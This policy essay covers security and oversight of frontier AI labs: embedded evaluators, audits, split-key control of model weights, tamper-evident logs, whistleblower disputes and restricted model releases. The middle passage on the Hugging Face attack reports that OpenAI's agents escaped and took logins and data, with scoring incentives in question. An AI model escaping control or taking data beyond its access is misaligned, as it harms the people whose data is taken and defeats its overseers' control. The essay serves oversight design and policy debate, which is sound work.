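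Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The pilot's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that it refused. That right is easy to grant and reveals nothing a thief could use.

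OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they won't show whether a spy could steal the weights. Labs need security audits to find that out. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked common specifications for the toughest kind of test attack second of all priorities in value for money. A lab could publish the security level it reached, the date and the auditor's name, and keep the list of weaknesses secret. Having a regulator assign the auditor would be better, because a lab could choose a lenient one.

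Confidential computing might let an outside evaluator test a model without either side learning the other's secrets, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The lab and the evaluator would first approve the test software together. The chip would then run it in a sealed area, and a check would confirm that the model inside is the same one the lab uses. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips available at the time could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

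In Belfield's example for data centres, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with a training run that the company hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Leicht thinks outside evaluators could weaken the intelligence agencies' claim that only they have the expertise. If private groups test models better than the NSA does, the government has less reason to make the work secret. But few such groups exist, and if a law required their approval, they would become another small set of people with a veto.

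### An investigator with power to demand records

Leicht also likes the idea of an AI counterpart to America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can compel people to hand over evidence but can't regulate airlines. An AI version could therefore see everything about an incident without gaining control over releases. He would be even happier if independent organisations had the same powers.

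The Hugging Face attack shows why an investigator might need to compel evidence. Members of Congress complained to Altman, in a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. Casar's office said in a follow-up that two published reports described the instructions and scoring incentives OpenAI had given the models without releasing them. It was also unclear what had happened to the logins and data the models took. METR had OpenAI's cooperation but still listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

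Courts can compel evidence too. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. But a company defending itself in court has good reason to say as little as possible, which is partly why American law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. An investigator of AI accidents with a similar rule might get franker answers. If it also investigated thefts, it could warn other labs how the thief got in.

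### OpenAI and its three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

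In a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, dispute this. Their cases differ:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.
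- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for that access to end, that the IT department failed to end it, and that she reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

They also deny leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If Wang's account is accurate, her case is about a badly managed email account and has little to do with outside scrutiny. The messages to METR and the policy in force at the time would probably settle much of Korbak's case. He and his colleagues say OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, which seems to conflict with the company's reference to "clear policies" unless it means older, more general ones.

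A lab needs to be able to fire people who give away its methods, and in a security log, sending internal documents to an evaluator looks much like sending them to a competitor. But if staff can't tell which conversations are allowed, cautious ones will stop talking to evaluators, and the lab will lose people who might have spotted a mistake. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal is already having this effect. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

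Confidentiality rules can even make weak security harder to fix. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relates Aschenbrenner's account of sending OpenAI's board a memo about poor protection against Chinese espionage. Aschenbrenner says the personnel department gave him an official warning for sending it. He also says the company later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him, although its main stated reason was a leak.

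A lab could avoid some of these disputes by putting in writing which staff may share what information with which evaluators, as the three researchers ask. In the remaining disputes, someone outside the company should be able to read the confidential evidence and overturn an unfair dismissal. California protects staff who report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, but that doesn't obviously help an employee dismissed over how he communicated with METR.

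Classified projects make this harder, because an employee who takes a classified concern to METR or a newspaper may be committing a crime. Leicht wants whistleblower protections to cover joint work between labs and the defence establishment. Whistleblowers on that work would need to report to someone with a clearance. Since 1998, American intelligence staff and contractors have been able to take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and, through that office, to Congress's intelligence committees. A law could extend that route to every lab employee on a classified AI project. It would also have to let the inspector general go to Congress directly, because in 2019 the acting head of the intelligence agencies withheld a complaint about the president from Congress for weeks.

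### Rules that bind executives too

Inside a lab, a stronger version of the two-person rule would split the key that decrypts the weights among five people, so that making a new copy requires at least three of them. Suppose each independent keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of going along with an improper request from the chief executive.

| Keys the chief executive controls | Chance of getting an improper copy |
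|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 1.4% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three | 100% |

The number of keys matters much less than who appoints the keyholders. The lab could give one key to an executive, one to its security chief, one to a board member and two to outside trustees, and require the board's consent before anyone dismisses a keyholder. This would also make theft harder, because a spy would have to recruit three of the five keyholders. The lab could still work, because even if each keyholder were unreachable a tenth of the time, at least three would be available more than 99 per cent of the time.

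The lab also needs a record that executives can't quietly change. In a tamper-evident log, every entry has a short fingerprint, which a program calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If anyone later alters an entry, none of the following fingerprints match. The lab sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, so nobody can rewrite the whole log without the auditor noticing. The auditor can't work out from the fingerprints what the entries contain. A serious limit is that the log records only what passes through the system, so it misses anyone who copies the weights by another route.

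A lab could keep its weights secret while publishing what its models can do, how they failed in tests and how many people have access to the weights. METR's November report on how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its own research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. The report did not disclose any weights. Publishing this kind of information helps spies choose which lab to steal from, though they can probably guess without it.

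A lab may also need time to fix a weakness before outsiders describe it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked for this in September. A fixed deadline would allow a reasonable delay without letting the lab block disclosure.

Some information is both a secret and a safety finding, as with the press leak that the three researchers deny. A new design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor might be a valuable trade secret, but the public would also want to know about it. A lab could explain the design to a regulator and its evaluators, and tell the public only that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

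### Room for smaller developers

Small labs could spread the fixed cost of strong security by sharing secure sites. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in measures that a single company can't justify commercially, which could include shared sites. If ten labs with annual revenue of $500 million each split the cost of the $1 billion package from the earlier example, each would pay a fifth of its annual revenue instead of twice its annual revenue.

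Like a merged project, a shared site would be a more attractive target for attackers than a single lab. Its operator could also ruin a tenant by refusing to renew its lease. The government could fund two or three sites with different operators, publish the terms of admission and require a good reason for removing a tenant. Confidential computing would help protect each tenant's weights from the other tenants and the operator.

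Belfield suggests a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. Allied governments would get a say that they lacked in June, but the partnership would eventually absorb the remaining projects, leaving it with no competitors.

Most developers should face no such duties. It makes sense to apply them only to models above some level of danger, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is until it exists. Belfield explains that governments use training computation as a stand-in for this reason. A law could use both measures by requiring developers who pass a computing threshold to notify the government and test the model, and requiring the expensive security only if the tests show the model is dangerous. The threshold for danger should rise as defences improve, and the duties should end once anyone can download an equally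 capable model.

Belfield would enforce such rules by letting only developers who accept oversight buy large numbers of advanced chips. That would be very effective, but it would also let officials put a company out of business without a trial, so a fine is a safer penalty for most violations.

Leicht also suggests that supporters of open-weight models pay for research into removing dangerous abilities so thoroughly that nobody can easily train them back in. If this worked, a small developer could publish a useful model without guarding it. He sees another opportunity in the White House's interest in a self-regulatory organisation, which would let private bodies do some of the work. The largest labs might then write the rules for their smaller competitors, unless the law reserved seats on the organisation for other people.

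### Who gets a restricted model

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, is the main example so far. It let defenders repair software before attackers had a comparable model, and the partners never held the weights. But Anthropic chose the partners, mostly large technology companies, and according to Leicht, the government stopped it from expanding the programme. Access for volunteers who maintain widely used server software therefore depended first on Anthropic and then on the government.

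Published criteria would give that volunteer a basis for challenging a refusal. Anyone in America or an allied country who maintains widely used software or runs a hospital, a water system or a bank might qualify, provided they meet certain security conditions. Applicants would get an answer within two weeks. Those refused would be told why and could have someone outside the company review the decision. Anthropic could publish how many organisations it had accepted and rejected without revealing who held the logins.

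Giving more defenders access increases the risk of misuse. If each partner has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an outsider use its login, the chance of at least one such lapse in a year is 39 per cent with 50 partners and over 99 per cent with 500. If each partner's chance were 0.1 per cent, Anthropic could serve 500 partners at the same risk as 50, so the security conditions matter more than the number of partners. The lapse in April came from contractors who labelled data, which suggests that the conditions should also cover suppliers.

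### One lab under these rules

A lab might train a model much better at writing exploits than anything the public can use, and plan to use it internally for four months before releasing it.

| Day | What happens | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model passes the danger threshold | The lab tells CAISI and moves the weights to machines with an upload cap and split keys |
| 20 | Government hackers steal a dummy file | The lab and its auditor get the details; officials who review releases don't |
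| 60 | The chief executive wants a private copy without safeguards | Three of the five keyholders refuse, and the request stays in the log |
| 115 | The NSA finds that the model threatens a military system | An official halts the release for ten days and gives the lab written reasons |
| 125 | The government asks for more time | A judge allows 30 days, and the public learns how long the delay will last |
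| 155 | The lab releases the model | The evaluators publish their findings |

Only some of these rules protect the weights. If the cap, the keys and the test attack together cut the monthly chance of theft from 5 per cent to 1, the chance of the model being stolen in its first four months falls from 19 per cent to 4. The judge and the evaluators do almost nothing to prevent theft, but without them the same security measures would leave control of the model to a few executives and officials whom nobody could check.

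The release is 35 days late, which uses up about a sixth of a seven-month lead over open models. The delay may be worthwhile if the military repairs its system, but foreign customers and smaller defenders have to wait too. The judge can't ask them how the delay harms them because the reason for it is secret. The lab's lawyer can challenge the evidence, but judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

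These rules leave other conflicts unresolved. They don't cover whether the NSA may keep secret an encryption weakness that the model discovers. If the NSA advised the lab not to trust a foreign researcher, she could lose her job over evidence that neither she nor her manager had seen. A reviewer with a security clearance could read that evidence, but that would help the researcher only if the reviewer was willing to contradict an intelligence agency.

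### Delay, extra insiders and defiant bosses

People responding to an attack shouldn't have to wait for three keyholders and a judge. One duty officer could have the power to shut a model off, while copying or releasing it would still require several people. OpenAI's central switch already allows a fast stop. Shutting down a model can also do harm if hospitals are using it to repair their software, so the officer's decision should lapse unless others confirm it within a day or so.

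Security staff worry instead that every auditor is one more person a spy could recruit. If 50 employees can reach the weights and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of stealing them, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent. Six evaluators with the same access and the same chance of stealing would raise it to 5.4 per cent. Most evaluators can work through an interface and need no copy, so the true increase should be smaller. Evaluators' notes are a bigger danger, because a list of a lab's weaknesses is very useful to a thief and an evaluator's office may be easy to break into. Transluce will work on site with OpenAI's devices, which reduces this risk but lets OpenAI control its assessors' equipment.

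The hardest objection to answer is that a determined executive or president can ignore all of these rules. A chief executive could fire the keyholders and dare the board to respond, and a president could disregard the judge. Leicht concedes that none of his remedies would hold against a government set on taking control, though he thinks many officials would rather not have it. The rules still force anyone trying to seize control to persuade or remove more people, and each refusal gives someone outside a reason to investigate. They are much less effective as voluntary promises. Altman's offer of employee-like access shrank within about two months, and the evaluators had no legal right to insist on it.
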